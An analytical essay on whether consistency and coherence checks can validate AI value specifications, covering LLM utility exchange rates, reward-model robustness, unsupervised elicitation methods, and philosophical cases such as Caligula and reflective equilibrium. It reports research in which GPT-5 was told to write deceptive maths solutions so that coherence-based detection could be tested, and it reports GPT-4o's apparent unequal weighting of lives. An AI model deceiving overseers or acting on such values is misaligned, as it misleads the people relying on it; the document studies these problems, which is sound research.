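The checks on wording, language and labels test the utilities' reliability. Their validity depends on what they are used for. Mazeika and colleagues use them to describe the model's own values, so they should predict what the model does when a decision has consequences. A hospital that let the model allocate kidneys would also need them to match the values of the people it serves. If GPT-4o really would let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person, the utilities would describe the model accurately but still be the wrong values for the hospital.

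Some evidence supports validity in the first sense. The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and compared the replies with the model's fitted utilities. The largest models named the painting with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But the fire was hypothetical, so the replies are still only evidence of what the models say they would do.

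*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain results and inferred their preferences from those choices. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced-choice procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices on average and never fewer than 88.9 per cent. The paper then used the rankings in experiments on behaviour and reported what its subtitle calls a "utility-behavior gap".

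So models newer than those of 2024 also have coherent preferences. But the accuracy figures do not measure which countries or religions the newer models rank first, or whether their rankings match GPT-4o's.

### What the models thought they were choosing

The most serious doubt about the exchange rates is that the question describes the options as "observations about the state of the world" and doesn't mention that saving one group means losing the other. A model could treat it as a choice between two pieces of news. Suppose a relief worker hears that ten people have recovered from a deadly illness in a city with hardly any clinics. Without thinking that lives there are worth more, she may be gladder than if they had recovered in Boston, because the news suggests that care in the poorer city has improved.

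Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each model judges an outcome against what it believes is already true, so a model that believed cancer had been cured might place little value on learning that it had. They report that this caused little distortion in practice. Yet an informal rerun of their published code suggests that the framing matters a good deal. With the original question, GPT-4o traded 5.9 Christian lives for one atheist life. When each option also stated that the people in the other group would die, the rate fell to 1.4, and the rate between American and Japanese lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7.

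GPT-4o fails the check for robustness to rewording only if the two versions of the question describe the same options. If the original question meant that one group lives and the other dies, the options are the same and the utilities are not robust. If the original was about two pieces of news, the new version is about something else, and GPT-4o can answer it differently without being inconsistent. But then the original rates do not show how many Americans GPT-4o would sacrifice for one Japanese person. Either way, the claim about trading lives loses much of its support.

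Forcing a model to choose may also create preferences where there are none. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) examined whether the cultural values researchers find in language models come from the models or from the design of the tests. When GPT-4o could choose a neutral answer, it consistently valued human lives equally. But a model trained to avoid offence might pick the neutral answer regardless of what it would do in a real decision, as a person might on a questionnaire. The two sets of answers conflict, and someone has to judge which is the better guide to the model's preferences.

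Other studies also found that consistency depends on the method. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) put the same moral choices to models in several phrasings and found important inconsistencies that a single phrasing would have hidden. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites similar work by Rozen and colleagues, who found that how coherent a model's values appeared depended strongly on how researchers elicited them.

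If GPT-4o's preferences are as stable as the original checks suggest, it is a working system that passed several structural tests while holding values that its examiners found repugnant. If the critics are right, it is a weaker example, because a broader test of rewording would have caught the problem. Such tests can expose a specification whose answers depend on incidental phrasing, but they can't show which answer to keep. A developer could train the model until every version of the question gave the same exchange rate, and the model would pass whether that rate was ten to one or one to one.

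### Reward models and paraphrase

The same issue arises with reward models like the one in the GPT-2 experiment. Their scores should not change when someone rephrases an answer. *reWordBench* (2025) tests this by applying 28 kinds of transformation to RewardBench, a standard set of questions that each come with a better and a worse answer. In one transformation, a language model paraphrases the text under instructions to keep the meaning "completely" the same.

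*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses the benchmark to compare three ways of training reward models, cautions that some of the more natural transformations may not preserve the meaning perfectly. One converts the text to speech and back, which could easily garble a name or a number. In that case, a lower score for the garbled version may be correct.

When a paraphrase preserves meaning, a reward model's consistency across wordings should be connected to its agreement with people. If the model reverses its ranking of two answers after the paraphrase but people's preference stays the same, the model must disagree with them in one of the two wordings. So if its ranking flips on 20 per cent of pairs, it is wrong at least 10 per cent of the time on average across the two wordings. Reducing the flips lowers this minimum error rate.

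A reward model that never changes its preference when texts are reworded could be right about every pair or wrong about every pair. A developer could make a model both steadier and worse by training it to prefer the longer answer, since few paraphrases would change which answer is longer. Finding out whether steadier models also agree better with people requires comparing them with people's judgements. To judge texts that language models produced, *reWordBench* used another language model, instructed to give the ranking that most humans would give. A win on that test shows agreement with a model's prediction of human opinion, and that prediction may share the reward model's mistakes.

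RewardBench's labels provide a more direct comparison because they record which answer is supposed to be better. Agreement with these labels is evidence of validity only to the extent that the labels are right, and the people who assemble such data often decide which labels to trust by checking whether the labels agree with one another.

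## Labels chosen because they agree with one another

Checking labels against one another takes little effort because it needs no further judge. One line of research relies entirely on such checks. It replaces human labels with a language model's and keeps whichever labels fit together best. This approach is most attractive for tasks that people judge badly, because a model trained to imitate people copies their misconceptions, and a model trained to please raters can learn to make errors that the raters miss. Much of this research labels statements as true or false, but the same methods can label one answer as better than another, and those labels are a value specification.

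### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for true answers in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of in what it writes. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?". The researchers make two copies of each question, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and feed both to the model. The activations of the two copies differ partly because of their endings. To remove that difference, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" copies from those of each "Yes" copy, and do the same for the "No" copies. They hope the main difference left is whether a copy states something true.

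They then train a probe, a small function p that turns activations into a probability that the text is true. If x⁺ is the "Yes" copy of a question and x⁻ the "No" copy, the probe's loss on that question is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

and training makes the average loss over all the questions as small as possible. The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes hedging, because otherwise a probe could get a perfect score by giving every text a probability of 0.5. A probe that gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives both 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The correct answers don't appear anywhere in the formula.

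Burns and colleagues expected this to work because a statement and its negation can't both be true, and they thought that few other features in a language model would have the same structure. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on the correct answers. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy on that model stayed high, at 83.8 per cent.

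### Any yes-or-no feature reaches the best score

The loss itself doesn't favour truth, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Let h be any feature that gives each question a 1 or a 0. Their Theorem 1 states that the probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has the lowest possible loss, and that its answers are exactly h. The proof only requires putting these values into the formula:

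- The first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
- The second term is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

For example, suppose h is 1 if the question contains a digit and 0 if it doesn't. The probe then assigns "No" to "Are cats mammals?" and "Yes" to "Is 22 + 59 = 237?". Both answers are wrong, but the loss is zero because the probe is completely confident and perfectly consistent. A set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, or about 10³⁰¹. Only one of these sets is correct, but every one has a probe with zero loss.

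A second theorem covers probes with imperfect scores. For any chosen questions, replacing the probe's probabilities for both copies of each with 1 minus those probabilities reverses its answers. The loss stays the same, provided its second term is slightly corrected to treat 0 and 1 alike. So for any probe and any set of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers.

Like the fragility theorems, these results show only that bad solutions exist. The probes researchers train are simple functions of the activations and can't express every feature. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the feature a probe learns depends on which one is most prominent in the activations, and that this may or may not be truth.

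One feature with zero loss is the exact opposite of truth. Burns and colleagues calculated accuracy with the labels "true" and "false" assigned each way and reported the higher figure, which requires knowing the correct answers. They also suggest that statements joined by "and" could in principle show which feature is truth. "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" is true only if both parts are true, but with the labels swapped, it would be labelled true if either part was. This test can distinguish truth from its opposite, but not from the beliefs of a consistent person who is mistaken. It also has no obvious equivalent for preferences, because a reversed ranking passes the same structural checks as the original.

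### Bananas and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested whether probes actually learn the wrong feature. They had probes classify film reviews as positive or negative, using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The unsupervised methods did this well with ordinary prompts. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. In many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting point, contrast-consistent search had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" with 100 per cent accuracy.

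Real data rarely contains anything so odd, so the next experiment inserted an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which was randomly positive or negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than represent the opinion itself. In either case, its answers are consistent and confident but don't identify the review's sentiment.

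In a third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt didn't give Alice's opinion on that text, but its examples showed her answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search reproduced Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. A user who checked such a probe only on albums and animals would have had no reason to distrust it.

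The effect wasn't universal. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic in the third experiment, and with a model trained to follow instructions, Alice's opinion had little effect on the film-review results until the prompt repeated it several times. But a probe trained on correct labels worked well throughout. The activations therefore contained the right answers, and the labels determined which of several consistent features the probe used.

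### Internal coherence maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method, internal coherence maximization, that requires more than consistency between a statement and its negation. A pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training on human preferences, labels a whole set of examples so that each label is easy to predict from the others.

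The score for a set of labels has two parts. The first is mutual predictability. For each example, the model sees all the other examples with their labels, and the researchers record the probability it gives to the label in question. They add up the logarithms of these probabilities. The second part, logical consistency, counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct, or preferring A to B and also B to A. The total is

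U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two and usually starts at 50.

The paper illustrates this with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. There are 16 ways to label them true or false. Only four of these labelings are logically consistent, because exactly one claim in each pair must be true. The probabilities below are made up to show how mutual predictability is used to choose among those four.

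| More harmless, according to the labels | Probability of each label given the others | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
| honesty and correct code | 0.95 | 4 × ln 0.95 = −0.2 |
| lying and hacking the tests | 0.70 | 4 × ln 0.70 = −1.4 |
| honesty and hacking the tests | 0.30 | 4 × ln 0.30 = −4.8 |
| lying and correct code | 0.30 | 4 × ln 0.30 = −4.8 |

The last two do badly because no familiar idea connects their labels. The second reverses the first and is also easy to predict, since it labels whatever is harmful as "harmless". It does worse than the first only because the model has learned from human writing what "harmless" means. The loss in contrast-consistent search didn't use any such knowledge, so the method couldn't tell the two directions apart.

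A typical set contains over a thousand examples, which is far too many to try every combination of labels. The method therefore searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent ways of labelling the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
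4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Early in the search, when T is 10, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of being accepted. By the time T has fallen to 1, the chance is less than 1 per cent. Accepting some of these changes early helps the search escape a poor set of labels. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels it has produced.

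### How well it works

Wen and colleagues compared this with training on labels from outside. The table gives the percentage of test examples that each method got right.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximization | Training on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
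| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

On the first two tasks, the outside labels were the correct answers, and the method did about as well without them. On the third, each outside label was one person's choice, and the model was tested on its agreement with the majority of four people. The model's own labels brought it closer to that majority than one person's labels did.

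Wen and colleagues at first thought their results were too good to be true. They removed all the correct labels from their files and ran the method again, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code and a different model. To check whether any labels of similar accuracy would do, they also added random errors to correct labels, but these labels worked much less well. They suspect that the method's labels better fit the model's own understanding of each task.

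The researchers then used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers according to which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the assistant. They trained a second assistant using a reward model based on human labels of the same quality as those Anthropic uses for its products. The two assistants scored about the same on average, though the first did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

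This is a considerable achievement for labels that no person supplied, but people still wrote the description of what the labels should measure, and another reward model, the one for Claude 4 Opus, graded the assistants. When Wen and colleagues tested the two Sonnet reward models directly on RewardBench, the one trained on human labels did better on average. The researchers also expect that people will still have to check whether a model interprets such descriptions as intended.

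### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make their method fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and paired poems so that only one in each pair mentioned it. This person would always prefer the poem that mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. Its labels matched the person's preferences no more often than random guesses would have.

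This failure matters more for value specifications than for facts. The sun lover's taste is simple, and labels based on it would be perfectly consistent. But nothing led the model to connect "better" with the sun, so nothing led the search to those labels over others that were easy to predict. Many real tastes are at least as strange. If the target values belong to one person or one hospital and differ from what people usually write, the method can choose labels that express somebody else's idea of better.

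Another experiment shows that people's labels can be just as consistent and still wrong. Five people compared pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and said which was more likely to be the man's. Their labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60 per cent of those on the test posts were correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model that labelled the posts for itself was right about 80 per cent of the time, nearly as often as one trained on the correct answers. The researchers knew which labels were better because the bloggers had stated their gender. They couldn't have worked it out by checking the labels for contradictions.

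### Cues that are easier to find than the truth

The benchmarks in these experiments may also have been unusually favourable. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder benchmarks and tested a range of methods on them. Some methods used no labels, and others learned from labels on an easy task, such as saying which of two numbers is larger. The researchers did not test internal coherence maximization, but they did test a related method that needs less compute, in which the model labels the examples repeatedly, each time with its previous labels in the prompt. Earlier work had found that the two methods produce labels of similar accuracy.

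In the first challenge, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, and the prompt included a misleading cue by saying that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. This tested for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what someone else thinks. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding stray punctuation to one solution instead changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense of its verbs by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a character is more salient in the model than punctuation or tense.

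The same pattern appeared in political statements from a fact-checking site. When the prompt asked about a statement's political leaning, the methods labeled it by leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, almost all of the methods still produced labels that matched political leaning more closely than factual accuracy.

In the second challenge, nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as they would be in a search for rare attacks. The methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. Their score was the chance that a randomly chosen safe sequence ranked above a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75. A method trained only on the easy task scored 0.87 with a large model but 0.67 with a smaller one.

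The third challenge mixed maths solutions with opinions on political questions that have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but every method was about equally confident in both. Specifying values raises many questions with no agreed answer, and a confident label on one of them may only reflect how clearly the model distinguishes liberal from conservative opinions.

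No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining several probes, or combining unlabelled examples with easy labelled ones, helped only in part. Canavan and colleagues could measure this because they had the correct answers for their test examples. People would use these methods mainly where they have no such answers, and the researchers warn that a failure there could go unnoticed until it does serious harm.

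### When coherence finds the right answer

Methods of this kind work very well on some tasks and fail on others. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set. That probability is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The probabilities come from what the model has already learned, which the paper calls the prior. Internal coherence maximization uses a close variant that predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

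One of their examples concerns sauces for burgers and fries. Suppose that the prior gives these probabilities to a customer's tastes:

| | Mayonnaise on burger | Mustard on burger | Other on burger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on fries | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Other on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

For burgers alone, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise, by 35 per cent to 30. But the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise on both foods, which has a probability of 30 per cent, while no other pair exceeds 17.5 per cent. Choosing the most coherent pair makes use of the link between the two answers, since people who like mayonnaise on one food like it on the other, but it still gives only the best guess about a customer nobody has asked. Even if the table describes the café's customers perfectly, mayonnaise on both is wrong for 70 per cent of them.

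Qiu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the case in which someone knows the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions. The method then looks for a full set of answers that fits the known ones and is also coherent. Let L be the number of bits needed to describe the correct answers under the prior, so that the prior gives them a probability of 2^(−L). With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of questions that the method gets right is at least

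1 − √[(4L + 2 log₂e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, if L is 20, meaning the correct answers have a prior probability of about one in a million, the method is guaranteed to get at least 70 per cent right. If L is 200, the guarantee drops to 10 per cent, and at 300 the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

A related theorem compares possible priors and shows that the one closest to the process that produces the correct answers gives the best guarantee. So coherence should recover the right answers when the model's prior already fits the data well. A good fit is plausible for school maths and common misconceptions, since pretraining data contains a great deal about both. A pretrained model's prior presumably gives very little probability to a set of judgements in which the better poem is always the one that mentions the sun.

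Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the theorem's limits. It gives a worst-case guarantee, and a method with a better guarantee may not do better in practice. It also assumes that some answers are already known. For methods that use coherence alone, they only conjecture that the prior can replace those known answers, because the model learned the prior from data that contained similar answers.

Experiments by Qiu and colleagues give some evidence that coherence can expose errors. They had GPT-5 write honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to small groups of related maths problems, then scored them with a far weaker model. The weak model gave the deceptive solutions higher probability than the honest ones when it scored them one at a time. But the honest solutions did more to make one another predictable, and a score based on this separated the two kinds much better. The researchers argue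 that a deceiver who made its answers plausible across many related problems would in effect have to tell the truth. This depends on the prior giving the truth a higher probability than any consistent set of falsehoods. They also caution that GPT-5 was told to deceive, and that the score might not catch deception that arises in other ways.

Pushing coherence too far can also make the answers worse. In one experiment, a small model revised its answers to 100 maths problems over 40 rounds, using its other answers as a guide. In the best setting, its accuracy rose from about 25 per cent to 36 per cent by the last round. But accuracy in each run's best round averaged 46 per cent, and that round usually came about halfway through. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping when accuracy or readability starts to decline, which requires someone to measure accuracy or read the answers.

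When asked whether their method might settle on a coherent conspiracy theory, they reply that the prior makes most such theories improbable because the theories contradict what the model has read. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the right answers. They also compare the method to reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises her moral principles and her judgements about particular cases until the two no longer conflict.

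## Coherent but abhorrent values in moral philosophy

A person who has removed every conflict between her principles and her judgements can still have terrible values. Moral philosophers disagree about whether she has made a mistake. Much of the argument concerns two imaginary people, a tyrant who wants others to suffer and a man who doesn't care about pain if it will come on a Tuesday.

### Caligula

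In 1999 the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor reputed to be cruel and erratic. This Caligula aims above all to make other people suffer, knows the relevant facts, never works against his own plans, and would keep his aim however long he thought about it.

Such values are easy to state formally. If Caligula's subjects are Ann, Ben and Cleo, and their utilities run from 0 to 1, his own utility can be 3 minus their total. This ranks outcomes the same way as the hospital's sum with every weight set to −1, which only the stronger Pareto conditions could rule out. Caligula has no reason of his own to accept those conditions, which would require him to treat his subjects' wanting something as a point in its favour.

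Gibbard was responding to Christine Korsgaard, who thinks nobody like this could be fully consistent. She argues that anyone who values anything must value her own humanity, meaning her capacity to choose her ends, and that consistency then requires her to value humanity in everyone else. Her critics dispute the last step. Caligula can reply that he values his capacity to choose because it is his, much as a miser values only his own money. Even if Korsgaard is right, the contradiction lies in what it means to value something, and checking his preferences against the axioms of expected utility would not reveal it.

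Normative realists, including Derek Parfit, hold that Caligula's values are mistaken even if they are consistent. They think some truths about what people have reason to do don't depend on anyone's attitudes.

In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Sharon Street argues that a person's reasons depend on the values she starts with and what follows from them, given the facts. A fully coherent Caligula who valued torturing people would therefore make no mistake by his own standards when he tortured them. Street thinks this is less shocking than it sounds. Hardly any human being could be that coherent, since cruel people usually have other attachments or false beliefs that conflict with their cruelty. If we imagined such a person in detail, he would seem so alien that we would be less surprised by his having reasons to torture. His reasons also wouldn't bind anyone else, and other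 people could have excellent reasons, by their own standards, to lock him up.

Many philosophers think this conclusion refutes Street's view, because they are surer that nobody has reason to torture for fun than they are of any theory of reasons. Street can explain their confidence by pointing to values that nearly everyone shares, but this explanation doesn't show that their belief is false.

The dispute matters little for a value specification, which can misstate someone's values whether or not moral truths exist. Suppose the hospital's software lists Caligula's values as those of Dana, a nurse. Street can't say that Caligula is mistaken to have those values, but she would agree that they aren't Dana's.

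Street's view also allows Dana to be wrong about what she should want. Suppose she opposes a painkiller only because she mistakenly believes it is addictive. By her own values she should support it, so a specification of her corrected values would differ from what she says today. But whoever writes that specification would still have to know which values she starts with, because the result depends on them. If all of Caligula's factual errors were corrected, he would still want to torture people and would be better at it.

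### Pain on future Tuesdays

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who cares about his pleasures and pains on every day except future Tuesdays. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a mildly painful one next Wednesday, even though he knows the agony will be as bad on Tuesday as on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, because the name of the day is no reason to care less about pain.

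Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, sets out Street's two versions of the man and adds a third. In one of Street's versions, his preferences change at midnight, and once it is Tuesday he minds the pain as much as anyone would. The hospital could exploit him. If he has a mild operation booked for Wednesday, he will pay $50 on Monday to exchange it for the agonising one on Tuesday, then another $50 early on Tuesday to change back, leaving him with his original booking and $100 less. His preferences at any one moment can still satisfy all the axioms, so he would pass a coherence check carried out on a single day.

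In Street's other version, a man called Indy has the same preferences all week, including on Tuesdays. A quirk of evolution has given him a weekly cycle, and on Tuesdays he is as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk might be on hot coals. Nobody can turn Indy into a money pump this way, and he no longer seems irrational.

Chappell replies that Indy isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, because on Tuesdays he doesn't suffer. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he would notice that he had stopped minding pain and conclude that it was Tuesday. A proper test needs someone whose pains feel the same every day and who cares about the date itself. Chappell therefore imagines a machine that can produce any experience and offers a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, after convincing the person that it is Wednesday. Someone indifferent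 to future Tuesdays would pick the intense suffering. Indy would either pick the moderate suffering, which would show that he cared about suffering all along, or pick the intense suffering and seem as irrational as Parfit's man.

This argument shows convincingly that Indy seemed sane because he wasn't suffering, but not that the man who picks the intense suffering contradicts himself. Chappell relies on intuition to call him irrational, and Street could still ask which of his own values he has betrayed. Swapping the days would reveal his preference, just as swapping nationalities revealed GPT-4o's, but someone would first have to decide that the day shouldn't matter, and it does matter to a patient who keeps the Sabbath.

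Indy's case also shows that a specification can fit someone's choices for years and still be wrong. "Pain on Tuesdays counts for nothing" and "only suffering counts" lead to the same appointments in every ordinary week. If he flew across the date line, the local calendar would no longer match his cycle, and a hospital that followed the Tuesday rule might operate on a day when he suffers.

### Reflective equilibrium

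Moral philosophers try to make their values fit together, usually through reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person begins with her considered judgements, the ones she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that account for them, and adjusts the judgements and principles until they agree.

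Suppose Ruth, a surgeon, believes that a hospital should save as many patients as it can. She also judges that a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to give his organs to five patients. She could limit her principle to ways of saving people that don't involve killing, or she could keep the principle and conclude that killing the visitor would be right. Either change removes the conflict. Rawls accepted that even one person might have more than one reflective equilibrium available to her, and in this case killing the visitor is right under one and wrong under the other.

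Rawls favoured a wide version of the method, in which Ruth also considers rival principles, the arguments for each, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. He doubted anyone could finish this, but the extra material can expose errors that Ruth would miss if she only made her existing opinions consistent.

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think people's confident moral beliefs are credible. Making those beliefs consistent might only produce a consistent set of prejudices. Suppose Victor, a doctor, thinks women should wait longer than men for pain relief. His principle is that relief should go first to those in the most pain, and he believes women exaggerate theirs. His judgement, principle and factual belief are consistent with one another.

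The wide version offers some protection against views like Victor's, because research on pain might show that his factual belief is false. Norman Daniels proposed a further safeguard: the background theories that support a person's principles should not rest on the same judgements as the principles themselves. If Victor thinks that women exaggerate only because he is convinced they should wait, his theory adds no support. But if he simply thinks that women's pain matters less, research on pain cannot contradict him, because that isn't a belief about how much pain anyone feels. Caligula is the extreme case, because he has no false belief left to correct.

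Peter Singer gave another argument against trusting the starting judgements. Many people would divert a runaway trolley away from five people onto a track where it would kill one, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Singer attributed the difference to emotional reactions that evolved when people could kill only at close range. He thought it made no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. Defenders replied that the wide version allows anyone persuaded by this argument to revise her judgement about the footbridge. Singer thought that a method which could accommodate every criticism in this way was close to empty. T. M. Scanlon accepted most of this charge, but pointed out that the method does forbid anyone to declare a class of judgements justified, or leave one out, before the process begins.

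Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) that following the method of reflective equilibrium correctly isn't enough if the starting judgements are bad. They considered someone who starts with the judgement that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. He could meet Rawls's conditions by being informed, calm and impartial, and then apply the method without error, but his final view would still be unreasonable. Admitting only judgements that are already reasonable would avoid this result, but then much of the justification would happen before the method begins.

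Most defenders reject such an entrance test, arguing that people should decide which judgements are reasonable during reflection, with every theory available. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* takes this position. Scanlon adds that we needn't regard someone as justified merely because he has followed the method carefully. We can review his starting points and revisions, and ask whether he or we made the better decisions. Knight compares the random killer to a scientist who seems to follow scientific procedure but whose unshakeable belief in creationism spoils his findings. The comparison is fair, but other scientists can recognise the creationist's error by looking at fossils, while we rely on our own judgement that random killing is wrong to recognise the killer's.

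Catherine Elgin holds that the commitments a person starts with must have some credibility of their own, because a set of beliefs may be mutually supporting only because it leaves out whatever counts against them. If the starting judgements are somewhat credible, their agreement can make them more so, as it does with the accounts of witnesses to a crime. But careful reflection doesn't guarantee that the starting judgements are credible. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral problems influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

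### Ten suspects and two witnesses

In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis used the example of witnesses to explain the value of coherence. Suppose several people, none of them very reliable, independently tell the same detailed story. They would be unlikely to agree unless the story were true. Laurence BonJour went further in 1985, arguing that the witnesses need no credibility of their own, provided they are independent and agree closely enough.

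A small example shows what agreement can add. Ten people are equally likely to have committed a theft, so each is guilty with a probability of 0.10. Two witnesses each name the thief 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise name any of the other nine at random. A witness therefore names a particular innocent suspect with a probability of 0.7/9, or about 0.078. If both independently name Jones, the probability that he is guilty is

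(0.1 × 0.3²) / [0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × (0.7/9)²] ≈ 0.62

Two witnesses have named Jones, and although each is usually wrong, he is now more likely guilty than not. If a third also named him, the probability of his guilt would rise to 0.86. Agreement is strong evidence here because a mistaken witness could name any of nine people, so two mistaken witnesses seldom name the same one.

The result depends on facts about the witnesses that a transcript of their testimony might not reveal:

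| The two witnesses who name Jones | Probability that Jones is guilty |
|---|---|
| independent, each right 30% of the time | 0.62 |
| the second copies the first | 0.30 |
| both guess at random | 0.10 |
| independent, each right only 2% of the time because they are protecting the thief | less than 0.01 |

The witnesses agree perfectly in every row. When the second copies the first, the detective has only one witness, whose testimony raises the probability that Jones is the thief to 0.30. When both witnesses guess, the probability stays at 0.10, because they are as likely to agree on any given innocent person as on the thief. When both protect the thief, their agreement almost clears Jones.

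Guesswork is the difficult case for BonJour, although he has a partial answer. A detective may not know whether her witnesses are guessing, and their agreement can help her find out. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that both saw the thief clearly and a 90 per cent chance that both are guessing. After one of them names Jones, she should put the probability of his guilt at 19 per cent. After both do, she should raise it to 57 per cent, because witnesses who saw the thief always agree and those who guess rarely do. But this works only because she allowed some chance at the start that they had seen the thief.

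A 10 per cent chance that the second witness copied the first lowers the original 0.62 to 0.48. Independent witnesses this unreliable agree only about 14 per cent of the time, whereas a copy always agrees with its original, so their agreement is also evidence of copying. The same worry applies to labels that a language model selected to fit together, since one model produced them all.

Erik Olsson concluded in *Against Coherence* (2005) that agreement among witnesses can't make up for a lack of independence or individual credibility. Even when witnesses are independent and credible, nobody can tell how much to trust a story just from how well its parts fit together. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence always gives the higher score to whichever set of reports is more likely to be true, even when everything else is equal. Olsson proved a similar result.

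The suspects can illustrate this too. Suppose three independent witnesses report that the thief is tall, has a beard and walks with a limp, and only Jones fits all three descriptions. In one town, each of the other nine suspects has exactly one of these traits. In another, three of the others have two of the traits and six have none. The table gives the probability that Jones is guilty.

| How much likelier a witness is to report a trait if the thief has it | Nine others with one trait each | Three others with two traits, six with none |
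|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 times | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The case against Jones is stronger in the first town if the witnesses are good, but very slightly stronger in the second if they are poor. The reports and the suspects' traits are the same in both rows, so a score based only on how well the reports fit together can't rank the towns correctly in both.

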